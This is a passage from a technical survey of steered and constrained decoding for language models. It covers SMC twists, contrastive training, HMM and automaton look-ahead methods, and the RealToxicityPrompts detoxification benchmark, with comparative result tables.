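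Soft Q-learning enforces the Bellman equation, as CD-Q does, but it squares the difference between logarithms, so errors in small probabilities still count. The true constraint enters only at the last token, so information about it has to pass back to the start of the text one prediction at a time.

SIXO (Lawson and colleagues, 2022) trains a classifier to distinguish prefixes of target texts from prefixes of ordinary base-model texts. In the two-token example, the classifier's odds would settle at 0.31/0.8, or 0.38, for "a" and 0.69/0.2, or 3.5, for "b", again a ratio of 1 to 9.

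### Measuring distance from the target

The tests of SMC steering scored samplers by the average logarithm of their estimate of Z, which is a lower bound on ln Z. When ln Z is unknown, a low average could mean either that the sampler is poor or that success is rare. Zhao and colleagues resolve this with an upper bound on ln Z that requires one exact sample from the target.

The program puts the exact sample among the particles and keeps it through every resampling step. The other particles proceed as usual. Because the set always contains this sample, the average logarithm of the estimate now lies above ln Z. With the faulty guide, the bounds quickly approach the true value of −1.35.

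| Particles | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.43 | −1.27 |
| 2 | −1.39 | −1.31 |
| 10 | −1.35 | −1.34 |

The gap between the bounds is an upper bound on the sum of the two KL divergences between the sampler's output and the target, one in each direction. A small gap therefore shows that the sampler is accurate, whereas agreement between repeated runs does not.

Once the bounds have determined ln Z, the same approach can evaluate any model q that reports the probability of its own outputs, including a fine-tuned one:

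KL from q to the target = average of ln( q(x) / (P(x) × c(x)) ) over texts from q, plus ln Z

KL from the target to q = average of ln( (P(x) × c(x)) / q(x) ) over texts from the target, minus ln Z

The divergence from the sampler to the target mainly penalizes bad outputs, while the divergence from the target to the sampler penalizes missing ones. For example, a sampler that always writes "b!" has a divergence of only 0.37 to the target, because "b!" is a likely target text. The divergence from the target to this sampler is infinite, because the sampler never writes "a!", which is also a possible target text.

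Rejection sampling can produce exact samples, given enough compute. In some tasks, ordinary sampling from the base model also produces them. One example is infilling, which means writing text that leads up to a given ending. If the base model writes 25 tokens and we treat the last ten as the required ending, the first 15 are an exact sample for that ending. This method doesn't work for an ending chosen in advance.

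Zhao and colleagues first used the bounds on a rare event. A small language model trained on simple stories had to continue "Once upon a time, there was a" with ten tokens that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of drafts per success, and importance sampling from the base model, with up to 2,048 texts, generally found none. SMC with the base model as proposal and a contrastive twist made the bounds converge, given enough particles. The twist-induced proposal needed orders of magnitude fewer particles, and resampling made no visible difference because, with a good twist, the proposal already favored the right tokens.

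### Contrastive twists against FUDGE

Zhao and colleagues then compared the training methods on three tasks. The first two were generating toxic stories of 20 tokens and one-star reviews of 10 tokens, both with graded classifier scores. The third was infilling 15 tokens before a 10-token ending, with results averaged over 2,000 endings. The table gives the KL divergence from proposal to target, then from target to proposal; lower values are better.

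| Method | Toxic stories | Reviews | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twist | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.93 / 8.87 |
| Soft Q-learning twist | 1.52 / 1.42 | 0.94 / 0.81 | 31.35 / 14.96 |
| SIXO twist | 1.71 / 1.98 | 0.73 / 0.59 | 20.34 / 7.43 |
| FUDGE twist | 3.24 / 2.00 | 1.01 / 0.77 | 60.93 / 19.85 |
| Distributional policy gradient | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.27 / 4.90 |
| Proximal policy optimization | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.37 / 14.07 |

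The last two methods train a sampler directly, without a twist. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) minimizes the divergence from the sampler to the target, and distributional policy gradient (DPG) minimizes the divergence from the target to the sampler. To keep the comparison fair, Zhao and colleagues trained both samplers to adjust the base model's probabilities, using the same kind of network as the twists.

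The contrastive twist was closer to the target than FUDGE on every task, in both directions of KL divergence. A rule for importance sampling puts the number of samples needed at about e^KL, where KL is the divergence from target to proposal. By this rule, the contrastive twist would need about three samples on toxic stories and FUDGE about seven. On infilling, the contrastive twist would need about 7,000 and FUDGE more than 400 million, so neither is usable with a few dozen particles. One contrastive infilling sample ended with "Mia liked to", which does not fit grammatically with the start of the required ending, "others and make them feel safe".

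FUDGE's result probably reflects slow learning more than a wrong objective, so more training might narrow the gap. On toxic stories, each method trained on about 200,000 sampled texts, while Yang and Klein used 10 million for their couplet guides. Even on an infilling task with only two tokens to generate before a one-token ending, FUDGE's divergence was 2.62, compared with 0.47 for the contrastive twist. The divergences are also for single texts drawn from each proposal, without the particles and final weights that would correct part of the error.

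PPO had the lowest divergence from proposal to target on toxic stories, but its higher value in the other direction suggests that it covered less of the target. On infilling, where training used exact target samples, DPG had the lowest divergence in both directions. In a separate test on toxic stories, replacing approximate training samples with an equal number of exact ones reduced DPG's divergence from 2.35 to 1.51 and the contrastive twist's from 2.99 to 2.54. Zhao and colleagues recommend DPG when exact samples are available and contrastive twists when they are not.

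These experiments all used small models (GPT2-Medium for the reviews and the story model for the other two tasks) and outputs of at most 20 tokens. Errors in the classifier also affect the final weight. In one longer example with a stronger toxicity target, the sampler produced a story about a girl whose thumb gets stuck in her shoe. The classifier rated it 88% likely to be toxic, probably because of words such as "suck", "hurt" and "cry".

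### Self-distillation for rare successes

Training a contrastive twist requires positive samples, which the twist's own proposal must generate. *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Kim, Nam and Lee, 2025) focuses on the problem that these samples are rare. It uses the same story model and toxicity classifier but raises the classifier's score to the tenth power, which concentrates the target on highly toxic text. This change lowered the acceptance rate of rejection sampling from 0.99% to 0.06% and raised the mean toxicity of accepted texts from 0.38 to 0.91.

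Their solution is to move the model that supplies the drafts closer to the target in several rounds.

1. The program trains a contrastive twist for the original base model.
2. It generates texts with twisted SMC.
3. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on those texts. This is the self-distillation step, since the model learns from its own steered output.
4. It trains a new twist for the fine-tuned copy, then returns to the second step.

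Without a correction, fine-tuning the copy would also change the target. Suppose fine-tuning raises the copy's probability of starting with "b" from 0.2 to 0.5. Conditioning the copy on the constraint would then give "a" a share of 10% instead of 31%. The method therefore multiplies each text's constraint score by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. This factor is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for "a" and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for "b", which restores the 31% share.

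After each round, the samples were closer to the target in toxicity and variety. They also had a better combination of the two than samples from models fine-tuned directly with DPO, which learns from preferred and rejected texts, or with GRPO. Later rounds needed fewer particles to reach a given toxicity.

The divergence from the target to the proposal fell from 7.97 to 7.03 in the first round, but only to 7.02 in the second. By the e^KL rule, this reduces the number of samples needed from about 2,900 to 1,100, still far more than the 50 particles used in testing. The acceptance rate and mean toxicity also imply that the divergence from the target to the unsteered base model is at most about 6.5. If Kim and colleagues measured both on texts of the same length, even the final proposal covered the target less well than the base model did. A proposal can write toxic text far more often than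 the base model and still have a larger divergence in this direction if it almost never produces some of the target's texts. The method also requires fine-tuning and storing a copy of the model for each constraint, so it loses one advantage of decoding-time steering.

### Finding undesirable outputs to train them away

Ordinary reinforcement learning directly reduces the probability of a bad output only when the model produces it. As training succeeds, this happens less often, so the remaining failures are rarely penalised. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) trains a second model to generate them. This model is a learned proposal for a target distribution that favours low-reward outputs but still reflects what the main model is likely to write. Alongside the usual reinforcement learning,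 training lowers the main model's probability of the outputs this proposal generates. The proposal is trained with a modified contrastive twist loss, which suits the aim of covering many kinds of failure.

The method, called RePULSe, achieved a better trade-off between average reward and the frequency of bad outputs than standard reinforcement learning, and the resulting models appeared more resistant to adversarial prompts. However, the robustness test used only ten prompts, and the largest model had about one billion parameters. Each RePULSe training step takes roughly twice as much computation, so the main comparisons gave every method the same number of samples, and RePULSe updated the main model half as often. Its advantage probably depends on training long enough that further ordinary updates would help little. A capable proposal model would be a hazard if it leaked, since its training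 rewards harmful output.

### The cost of a twist

Zhao and colleagues needed up to nine hours on one GPU to train a twist, and usually less than four, for short outputs from small models. The size of the twist network also affects how much computation every later request takes. A single new output layer on the base model adds almost no computation but was too limited to learn good twists. A three-layer network on top of the frozen base model generally worked well and added little computation. A separate transformer roughly doubled the computation per token and was clearly worthwhile only for infilling.

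*Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) applies small twist networks of this kind to diffusion language models. These models start with a fully masked text and fill in the positions over many steps, in no fixed order, so the "prefix" is a partly masked text. The twist network reads the base model's last layer and lengthens one model run by 0.4% to 4.6%. A single step can fill in many positions, which leaves too many possible next states to score them all, so the twist only weights particles and doesn't shape the proposal. As a result, the weights are often very unequal, and on toxic text the sampler resampled at 92% of steps.

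Contrastive training again did better than regression on sampled outcomes, especially with few particles. On toxic text with four particles, a second classifier not used for steering gave average scores of 0.81 for the contrastive twist and 0.54 for the regression twist. With 16 particles, both averaged 0.93. Better training can also reduce the number of particles needed during generation. A twist trained using 16 particles to find positive samples did slightly better when generating with four particles than a twist trained using four did when generating with 16.

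Kim and colleagues also calculated when training pays for itself, compared with SMC that estimates the twist by sampling a completion at every step.

| Task | Seconds per sample, sampled estimates | Seconds per sample, trained twist | Training hours | Samples to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic text | 1.86 | 1.44 | 6.7 | 56,727 |
| DNA sequences | 2.78 | 0.52 | 1.1 | 1,716 |
| Proteins | 109.16 | 2.04 | 6.0 | 202 |
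| Chat responses | 6.77 | 3.86 | 55.0 | 67,940 |

Every particle counts as a sample, so 56,727 samples are about 3,500 runs with 16 particles. The break-even point comes early for proteins because the scoring model takes more than a second per call. For toxic text and chat responses, Kim and colleagues suggest that sampled estimates may be preferable when only a few outputs are needed. The break-even point should come sooner for left-to-right models because they have to generate rollouts token by token, whereas a diffusion model gets a rough completion from the run it has already made.

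### The case for hand-written checks

Neither group compared a learned twist with a hand-written prefix check, so the choice depends on what each one requires and what it can detect. A hand-written check needs no training data or GPU time before the first request, and it can change as soon as the constraint does. It can also rule out a text with certainty, like the SQL check from Loula and colleagues. A learned twist for SQL would need valid queries as positive samples, and a twist trained on one database might be useless for another. Kim and colleagues leave yes-or-no rewards, the usual kind for checkable constraints, to future work.

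The number of outputs and the rarity of success matter most. For the ten-token toxic continuations, Zhao and colleagues trained the twist on about five million sampled texts. If rejection sampling needs 100,000 to 500,000 drafts per success, the training pays for itself after roughly 10 to 50 outputs. With a success rate of 26%, as in the two-token example, even a perfect guide saves only 2.8 drafts per output, and the same training would take 1.8 million outputs to pay off. (An easier constraint would also need less training.)

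One twist can sometimes serve many constraints. The infilling network received the required ending as an input, so Zhao and colleagues did not have to train a new one for each ending. In principle, a twist for SQL could also take the database's table definitions as input. However, divergences were much higher on infilling than on the single-constraint tasks, so this flexibility may require a larger network or more training.

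A twist is most useful for properties such as toxicity or tone, where nobody can write a reliable rule for judging an unfinished sentence. For code and queries, a grammar mask can restrict the proposal and a hand-written check can remove particles that have already failed, while the twist ranks the rest.

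## Exact look-ahead in a simpler model

Besides training a guide or sampling continuations, one can calculate the success probability exactly in a much simpler language model that imitates the base model. The next-token rule then becomes

steered probability ∝ base model's P(token | prefix) × simple model's P(C | prefix + token)

The training, called distillation, happens once per base model. The same simple model can then serve any constraint for which the calculation is feasible.

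### A backward pass with two hidden states

The simple model is usually a hidden Markov model (HMM). At each position, an HMM is in one of a fixed number of hidden states, and that state alone determines the probabilities of the current token and the next state. This is a crude description of language, but it makes the future depend on the past only through the current hidden state.

Suppose an HMM has two states, calm and heated. At each step, it moves from calm to heated 10% of the time and from heated to calm 30% of the time, and otherwise stays in its current state. Half the tokens emitted in the heated state are insults, and none of those emitted in the calm state are. The constraint forbids insults.

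The calculation starts at the end of the text. With no tokens left, nothing can break the constraint, so both states have a success probability of 1. With one token left, the success probability for calm is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. Each further row uses the values in the row above it. With two tokens left, the success probability for calm is 0.9 × 1 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.65 ≈ 0.89.

| Tokens left | Success probability from calm | Success probability from heated |
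|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.45 |

During generation, a forward pass computes the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. Suppose the heated state has a probability of 10% after the candidate "Thanks" and 60% after "Frankly". With two tokens left, "Thanks" has a success probability of 0.9 × 0.89 + 0.1 × 0.51 = 0.85, and "Frankly" has 0.66. If the base model assigns the two equal probability, steering gives "Thanks" a probability of 56%.

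An HMM with 4,096 hidden states needs about 17 million multiplications per position to pass values between states, so adding up the probabilities of every continuation is practical.

### TRACE: one weight per token

Weng and colleagues use this calculation for constraints scored by a classifier. Their method, TRACE, has four steps.

1. The base model writes ten million texts without a prompt, and an HMM with 4,096 hidden states learns to imitate them. For GPT-2 Large, the writing took about 18 hours on one GPU and the HMM training took two.
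2. For each attribute, such as non-toxicity, the program fits one weight between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary. The score of a text is the product of its tokens' weights.
3. A backward pass calculates the expected product of the weights still to come. It works like the example above, with graded weights in place of a ban. If insults had a weight of 0.2, a token from the heated state would contribute 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 instead of 0.5.
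4. During generation, the program combines the cached results with the forward pass and the weight of each candidate token, then applies the steering rule.

The results of the third step depend on the hidden state and the number of tokens left, but not on the prefix, so the program can store them and reuse them for every later request. Generating one text at a time took about 1.1 times as long with steering as without it.

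A new attribute needs new weights and a new backward pass, but no new HMM. Fitting the weights took at most about ten seconds once an existing classifier had scored the texts. Weng and colleagues sharpen those scores before fitting. A text that the toxicity classifier rates 20% likely to be harmless gets a target of about 0.00002, and one rated 50% gets 0.95. This sharpening changes the target distribution, as the exponent in GeDi does. A similar setting during generation lets the user trade fluency for stricter control.

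A product of single-token weights can't represent word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same score. It can't represent negation either. If "terrible" has a weight of 0.3, "not terrible" scores at most 0.3, because no weight exceeds 1 and so no other word can raise the score. Long texts can also score low even when every weight is close to 1. For example, 200 tokens with a weight of 0.995 each have a product of only 0.37.

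Weng and colleagues found that the simple per-token classifier matched the original toxicity scores less closely than a neural classifier did, with a cross-entropy loss of 0.386 compared with 0.007. In their detoxification tests, TRACE still steered better than GeDi and FUDGE, so good look-ahead can more than make up for a less accurate classifier.

### Role-playing and combined attributes

In a role-playing test, Weng and colleagues adapted TRACE to 76 characters, from Abraham Lincoln to Thor, by fitting weights for each one using about 300 questions and answers. Fitting took around three seconds per character. With GPT-2 Large, TRACE scored higher than prompting with a written role instruction for the vast majority of characters.

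However, the same classifier both steered the text and scored it, which favors TRACE. GPT-2 Large is also poor at following instructions, so the baseline was weak. The published samples suggest that the method reproduces a character's vocabulary better than their voice. When asked to define freedom, the Thor version, based on the newer Gemma-2B, mentioned Loki, Odin and a "mighty Norse god", while the Lincoln version listed kinds of freedom and sounded little like Lincoln.

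The second test was to generate text that was both political and non-toxic. The table gives results for GPT-2 Large on 7,500 prompts. Toxicity is again the score of the most toxic of 25 continuations per prompt, and the political score is an average on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Steering | Toxicity | Political score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.386 | 0.169 | 25.7 |
| Non-toxic only | 0.186 | 0.168 | 27.3 |
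| Political only | 0.379 | 0.333 | 29.3 |
| Both | 0.190 | 0.344 | 29.7 |
| Both, stronger political steering | 0.187 | 0.516 | 32.8 |

Each attribute changed almost as much when the two were combined as it did alone, with no joint training data. This test is easier than it sounds because the two attributes were not significantly opposed in the data. The same classifiers labelled the training texts and scored the outputs.

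The paper describes two non-equivalent ways to combine attributes. The first multiplies two sets of token weights, which gives a new per-token classifier and keeps the backward pass exact for the HMM. The second multiplies two finished forecasts, which can misrank tokens, as it can with FUDGE guides.

### Adding an automaton

Program-checked constraints need a representation that captures word order, such as a finite automaton. A finite automaton reads a text one token at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed number. Three states are enough to check that the phrase "gets cold" appears: the phrase has not started, the last word was "gets", and the phrase has appeared. A text passes if the automaton ends in the third state.

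*Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) combines such automata with an HMM in a method called Ctrl-G. The backward pass now calculates a value for each pair of hidden state and automaton state. The computation grows with the text length, the number of automaton transitions and the square of the number of hidden states.

A small example from Dang and colleagues shows what the calculation adds to token masking. The base model generates three binary digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the constraint requires exactly one 1. The valid strings are 001, 010 and 100, and each should appear a third of the time. An HMM with one hidden state can match this base model exactly, so the table needs only the automaton's states.

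| Digits left | Success probability with no 1 yet | Success probability with one 1 so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.375 | – |

With two digits left, the success probability is 0.5 if the first digit is 0 and 0.25 if it is 1. The sampler therefore starts with 0 two thirds of the time, which is correct. Masking checks only whether each probability is zero. Neither is, so it starts with 1, and therefore produces 100, half the time.

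The steering rule assigns zero probability to any token that leaves no valid ending. Every finished output is therefore valid even if the HMM imitates the language model poorly, whereas a trained guide such as FUDGE only makes failures less likely. On CommonGen, a benchmark in which models write a sentence containing three to five given concepts, Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-2 Large satisfied the constraint 47% of the time with FUDGE and 100% with Ctrl-G.

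The HMM's probabilities make those valid outputs more natural. When a sentence had to end with "in the park", a masking tool attached the phrase to an unrelated fragment ending in "an heavily secured", while Ctrl-G wrote "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

### Endings that fit the token budget

Dang and colleagues permit a token only if a valid completion fits in the remaining tokens, so that masked text doesn't reach the length limit unfinished. Their program works backward from the limit and records, for each automaton state and number of tokens left, whether a valid ending is possible. This is the same as the backward pass, except that it records only whether each probability is positive.

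Suppose a text has two open braces and three tokens left. Another opening brace would leave two tokens to close three braces, so the mask blocks it. Blocking such tokens ensures that every output is valid by the time it reaches the limit. This method, called globally constrained decoding, is almost as fast as ordinary masking.

The main test used 1,000 requests that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to answer by calling the right function with the right arguments, within 128 tokens. Both masks served as proposals for SMC. With ordinary masking, 95.3% of the JSON outputs were valid with four particles and 95.4% with 16. In a Python-like format, the figures were 98.1% and 99.2%. With the budget mask, every output was valid in both formats.

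A valid ending can still be a poor one. If the model is halfway through a long argument when the budget runs out, the mask can only cut the argument short. The mask also doesn't correct the bias between valid outputs, so in the three-digit example the model still produces 100 half the time.

### Adding how likely the endings are

To reduce this bias, Dang and colleagues multiply the automaton with an HMM distilled from the base model. Their proposal mixes two predictions of the next token:

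proposal ∝ (base model's probability)^w × (HMM's probability, given the constraint)^(1 − w)

The weight w has to be tuned. The proposal differs from the steering rule in TRACE and Ctrl-G because it also uses the HMM's own preferences among tokens. Even with a perfect HMM, the proposal isn't exact. In the three-digit example, setting w to 0.5 gives a first digit of 0 a probability of 59% instead of 67%. SMC's importance weights correct this error, along with errors in the HMM, as the number of particles grows.

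The table shows percent accuracy on JSON function calls and on 500 questions from Spider, a benchmark for turning questions into SQL queries. All times come from the function-calling test, run on one GPU with 16 texts at once.

| Proposal | Milliseconds per token | Function calls: 1, 4, 16 particles | Spider: 1, 4, 8 particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token masking | 1.83 | 66.4, 69.3, 69.7 | 59.8, 65.4, 67.2 |
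| Budget mask | 1.86 | – | 59.0, 66.8, 69.0 |
| Automaton with 1,024-state HMM | 5.26 | 65.4, 70.2, 71.5 | 56.2, 67.9, 69.1 |
| Automaton with 16,384-state HMM | 17.30 | 66.5, 70.5, 71.6 | – |

On function calls, four particles with the small HMM did better than 16 with ordinary masking. Part of this gain must come from the budget, since about 5% of the masked outputs were invalid. The larger HMM improved accuracy only slightly and took three times as long per token. Eight particles with the small HMM reached 71.1% accuracy, higher than four particles with the large HMM, and should take less time.

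With eight particles on Spider, most of the gain over ordinary masking came from the budget mask, and the HMM added only 0.1 percentage points. With a single particle, the HMM lowered accuracy because nothing corrected the proposal. If time grows in proportion to the number of particles, and the function-calling times apply here, eight particles with the budget mask would be faster and more accurate than four with the HMM.

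Dang and colleagues also used the HMM's success probability as a twist. They tested this on CommonGen with GPT-2 Large and a limit of 32 tokens. The HMM proposal and twist together reached a given BLEU score with far fewer particles than ordinary masking needed.

For the 8-billion-parameter model, distillation took about two GPU hours to generate two million texts, plus 0.2 to 3 hours to train the HMM. Each token then took 3 to 10 times as long to generate with the HMM as without constraints, compared with 1.1 times as long for TRACE. TRACE has no automaton to multiply with the HMM, and its figure is for generating one text at a time, when the base model is slower per token.

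### Trained and uniform models

If the HMM only has to rank valid continuations, an untrained one might be good enough. In *Meta-Ctrl*, Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this on plans for household robots. Each plan must be a list of actions in JSON and must make physical sense. For example, the robot has to open the dishwasher before it can put a plate inside.

A single automaton that read tokens and tracked both the format and the state of the room would have about 350 million states and need 107 terabytes of memory. Meta-Ctrl instead uses one automaton that reads tokens to track the format and another that reads whole actions to track the room. Together they have 57,000 states and need 1.6 gigabytes.

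The uniform HMM treats all actions as equally likely, so its forecast depends only on the share of possible continuations that are valid. The trained HMM learned from plans the base model wrote without constraints. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved with Llama 3 8B in two simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. The model wrote either the robot's actions or a sequence of subgoals.

| Method | VirtualHome actions | VirtualHome subgoals | BEHAVIOR actions | BEHAVIOR subgoals |
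|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 21.3 | 48.8 | 10 | 22 |
| Automata, no language model | 83.8 | 72.5 | 31 | 52 |
| Masking with both automata | 81.7 | 88.7 | 33 | 38 |
| Uniform HMM | 90.7 | 88.4 | 36 | 41 |
| Trained HMM | 90.4 | 89.9 | 34 | 36 |

The trained and uniform HMMs performed almost equally well. The 0.3-point difference on VirtualHome actions is about one task in 342. On BEHAVIOR subgoals, the trained HMM solved fewer tasks but produced more plans that ran to completion, 66% versus 59%. Training it on more varied plans raised its success rate there from 36% to 42%, so the choice of training texts mattered as much as whether to train.

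Yidou-Weng and colleagues attribute the trained HMM's losses to actions that are necessary but rare. For example, plugging in an appliance never occurred in about 100 million sampled tokens, so an HMM that imitates those samples faithfully gives it almost no probability and penalizes steps that the task requires. The uniform HMM has no bias against rare actions.

These tests measured success with greedy decoding, which always takes the highest-scoring token, so they don't show that a uniform HMM brings samples closer to the target distribution. In the two-token example, where "!" is valid and "?" is not, a uniform model gives both "a" and "b" a success probability of 0.5, so the share of "a" stays at 80% instead of falling to 31%.

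Much of the improvement came from the automata, which contain the goal and many of the rules of the simulated world. Searching the automata without a language model solved most VirtualHome tasks, and on BEHAVIOR subgoals it did better than every method that used a language model. The choice of constraint also matters. With only the format automaton as a mask, 97.3% of VirtualHome action plans ran without errors but only 1.4% achieved their goal, because the model tended to write very short plans that did nothing useful.

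Meta-Ctrl had a negligible effect on decoding time, which was 20.6 milliseconds per token with it and 20.9 without it. Building the two automata added about three seconds per task. The HMMs had only 128 hidden states, which helps explain why the overhead was much lower than in the function-calling test.

### Errors in the imitation

The forecast is exact for the HMM, so any error comes from how imperfectly the HMM imitates the language model. In the two-token example, an HMM with separate hidden states for "a" and "b" could give the correct success probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. An HMM that didn't distinguish them would give 0.26 for both, so it wouldn't steer the choice of the first token.

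With an automaton, a poor HMM doesn't cause invalid outputs, so validity tests won't detect it. The likely symptoms are awkward text, required words that appear only near the length limit, and, in SMC, very unequal weights. Accuracy below that of masking with one particle, as on Spider, is another warning sign.

When a classifier defines the constraint, a poor HMM can weaken the steering itself. Weng and colleagues distilled one HMM for Gemma-2B from ten million texts and another from one million. The smaller data set raised toxicity modestly, from 0.189 to 0.195. TRACE has no importance weights, so it does not correct the remaining error.

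An HMM trained on text written without prompts may also forecast badly when the base model is following a long instruction. The calibration check for trained guides can detect this.

The guarantee of a valid output also depends on how accurate the written constraint is. On BEHAVIOR, Meta-Ctrl's rules rejected 17 of the 100 reference plans. When the rules made a task impossible, the program fell back to checking only the format.

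### Constraints with no small automaton

For texts of limited length, some automaton can check any yes-or-no constraint, but it may be far too large to build. For example, suppose the twentieth token from the end must be a keyword. A deterministic automaton, which is in exactly one state at a time, must record which of the last 20 tokens were keywords, and this takes about 2^20 states, or a million.

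A nondeterministic automaton can be in several states at once and needs only about 20 states for this rule. Dang and colleagues used one with 31,858 states for SQL because the deterministic version exhausted the computer's memory. However, a valid text may have several paths through the automaton, and the simple backward pass counts it once per path. In SMC, the importance weights correct this double counting.

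In *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*, Sun and Meel (2026) avoid the double counting by sampling valid endings from the HMM and assigning each to a single path. They tested 500 constraints from ten families chosen to be hard for deterministic automata, with a time limit of 256 seconds. The table gives results for Gemma-4-E2B. Another language model graded quality from 1 to 4, and the scores cover only outputs that satisfied the constraint.

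| Method | Constraints satisfied | Seconds | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 45.4% | 1.0 | 2.70 |
| Token masking | 100% | 2.5 | 1.84 |
| Ctrl-G | 43.4% | 155.6 | 2.71 |
| Sampled count | 100% | 28.5 | 2.48 |

In one masked output, the word "end" appeared dozens of times before the model satisfied the constraint near the length limit. Sun and Meel attribute Ctrl-G's slightly higher quality to its exact calculation. But the sampled estimates were off by at most 0.3% in the 232 cases that could be checked exactly, so Ctrl-G more likely scored higher because it finished mainly the easier constraints.

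Their theory also guarantees that the output distribution is close to that of exact HMM guidance, but the guarantee is weak at the settings they used. The bound on total variation distance is the permitted error times the text length, or 0.1 × 64 = 6.4, far above the maximum distance of 1. The bound also leaves out the difference between the HMM and the base model.

A finite automaton can't practically represent whether a program returns the right answer, so such checks have to stay in the particle weights. It also can't represent brackets or clauses nested to any depth, which need a context-free grammar. A method exists for approximately counting the texts that such a grammar allows, but the best known bound on its running time grows with the 57th power of the text length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by about 10^17.

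## Side-by-side tests on toxicity, sentiment and topic

Experiments rarely compare learned guides with sampling methods. Toxicity is the main exception, because most researchers who work on it use the same benchmark. Tests on sentiment and topic are smaller and differ from paper to paper.

### The detoxification benchmark

The prompts come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences from web pages, each split into an opening and a continuation. The usual procedure follows the DExperts experiments by Liu and colleagues.

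1. Take 10,000 openings that are not toxic themselves.
2. Generate 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each opening.
3. Send every continuation to the Perspective API, a Google service for moderating online comments. It returns a score from 0 to 1, which estimates the probability that the text is toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion.
4. Average the highest of the 25 scores over all prompts, and count the prompts with at least one score above 0.5.
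5. Measure perplexity under GPT2-XL, and variety with distinct-2 and distinct-3.

If every continuation had a 1% chance of being toxic, 22% of prompts would have at least one toxic continuation.

### TRACE's table

Weng and colleagues used this benchmark to compare nine other methods with TRACE, which forecasts toxicity using a hidden Markov model. Only one of the nine, MuCoLa, samples whole texts. It comes from *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov, 2022). MuCoLa starts with random tokens at every position and repeatedly shifts all their embeddings at once, following a gradient toward text that has high probability under the base model and passes the classifier. Each shift adds random noise, so repeated runs give different texts, and then replaces each embedding with that of the nearest token.

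The table gives the results for GPT-2 Large. DAPT is ordinary fine-tuning on harmless text, while PPO, Quark and DPO train the model with rewards or preferences.

| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Prompts with a toxic output | Perplexity | Distinct-2 | Relative time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.385 | 25.4% | 25.6 | 0.87 | 1 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 21.7% | 60.0 | 0.84 | 2–3 |
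| FUDGE | 0.302 | 37.1% | 13.0 | 0.78 | – |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.4 | 0.84 | 2–3 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 51.8% | 32.6 | 0.86 | 40 |
| MuCoLa | 0.308 | 8.8% | 29.9 | 0.82 | 15–20 |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 36.0% | 31.2 | 0.84 | – |
| PPO | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.3 | 0.80 | – |
| Quark | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.5 | 0.80 | – |
| DPO | 0.180 | 2.6% | 21.6 | 0.76 | – |
| TRACE | 0.187 | 2.6% | 27.5 | 0.87 | 1.1 |
| TRACE, stronger steering | 0.163 | 1.6% | 29.8 | 0.85 | – |

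At face value, TRACE beats GeDi, DExperts and MuCoLa in every column. DPO is about as good on toxicity but produces less varied text. The pattern was similar on Gemma-2B, with 1,000 prompts. Toxic outputs appeared for 23% of prompts without steering, 6% with DPO and 2% with TRACE. Distinct-2 was 0.86, 0.74 and 0.86, respectively.

But PPLM and DAPT appear to make GPT-2 more toxic than no steering at all, which is suspicious. Weng and colleagues copied most of the baseline results from papers published in 2021 and 2022. Kumar and colleagues report the same figures for GeDi and DAPT, but their unsteered GPT-2 has an average maximum toxicity of 0.527 and produces a toxic output for 52.0% of prompts. Compared with that baseline, PPLM has almost no effect and DAPT reduces toxicity.

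The likely reason is that Perspective changed. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used Perspective to rescore the RealToxicityPrompts openings about two and a half years after the original scoring. The number rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They also rescored the same published outputs of UDDIA, a newer detoxification method, and the average maximum toxicity fell from 0.332 to 0.236.

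A rough correction is to compare each method with the unsteered result from the same period.

| Method | Reduction in average maximum | Reduction in prompts with a toxic output |
|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | 17% | 29% |
| GeDi | 31% | 58% |
| DExperts | 40% | 75% |
| MuCoLa | 42% | 83% |
| TRACE | 51% | 90% |
| DPO | 53% | 90% |

TRACE still leads the other decoding methods, but by less than in the original table. The same correction would give Quark reductions of 63% and 93%, ahead of TRACE at its normal strength. However, Quark's scores date from 2022, and Perspective may already have become more lenient by then. The correction also assumes that the change in Perspective changed every method's scores by the same proportion. Pozzobon and colleagues found this roughly true for GeDi, DExperts and PPLM, but not for DAPT or UDDIA.

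For FUDGE, the corrected table lists an average maximum of 0.437, as Kumar and colleagues report. The 0.302 in TRACE's table is probably a copying error, because Kumar and colleagues report that number for DExperts, and the rest of the row matches their results for FUDGE.

### Reading the columns together

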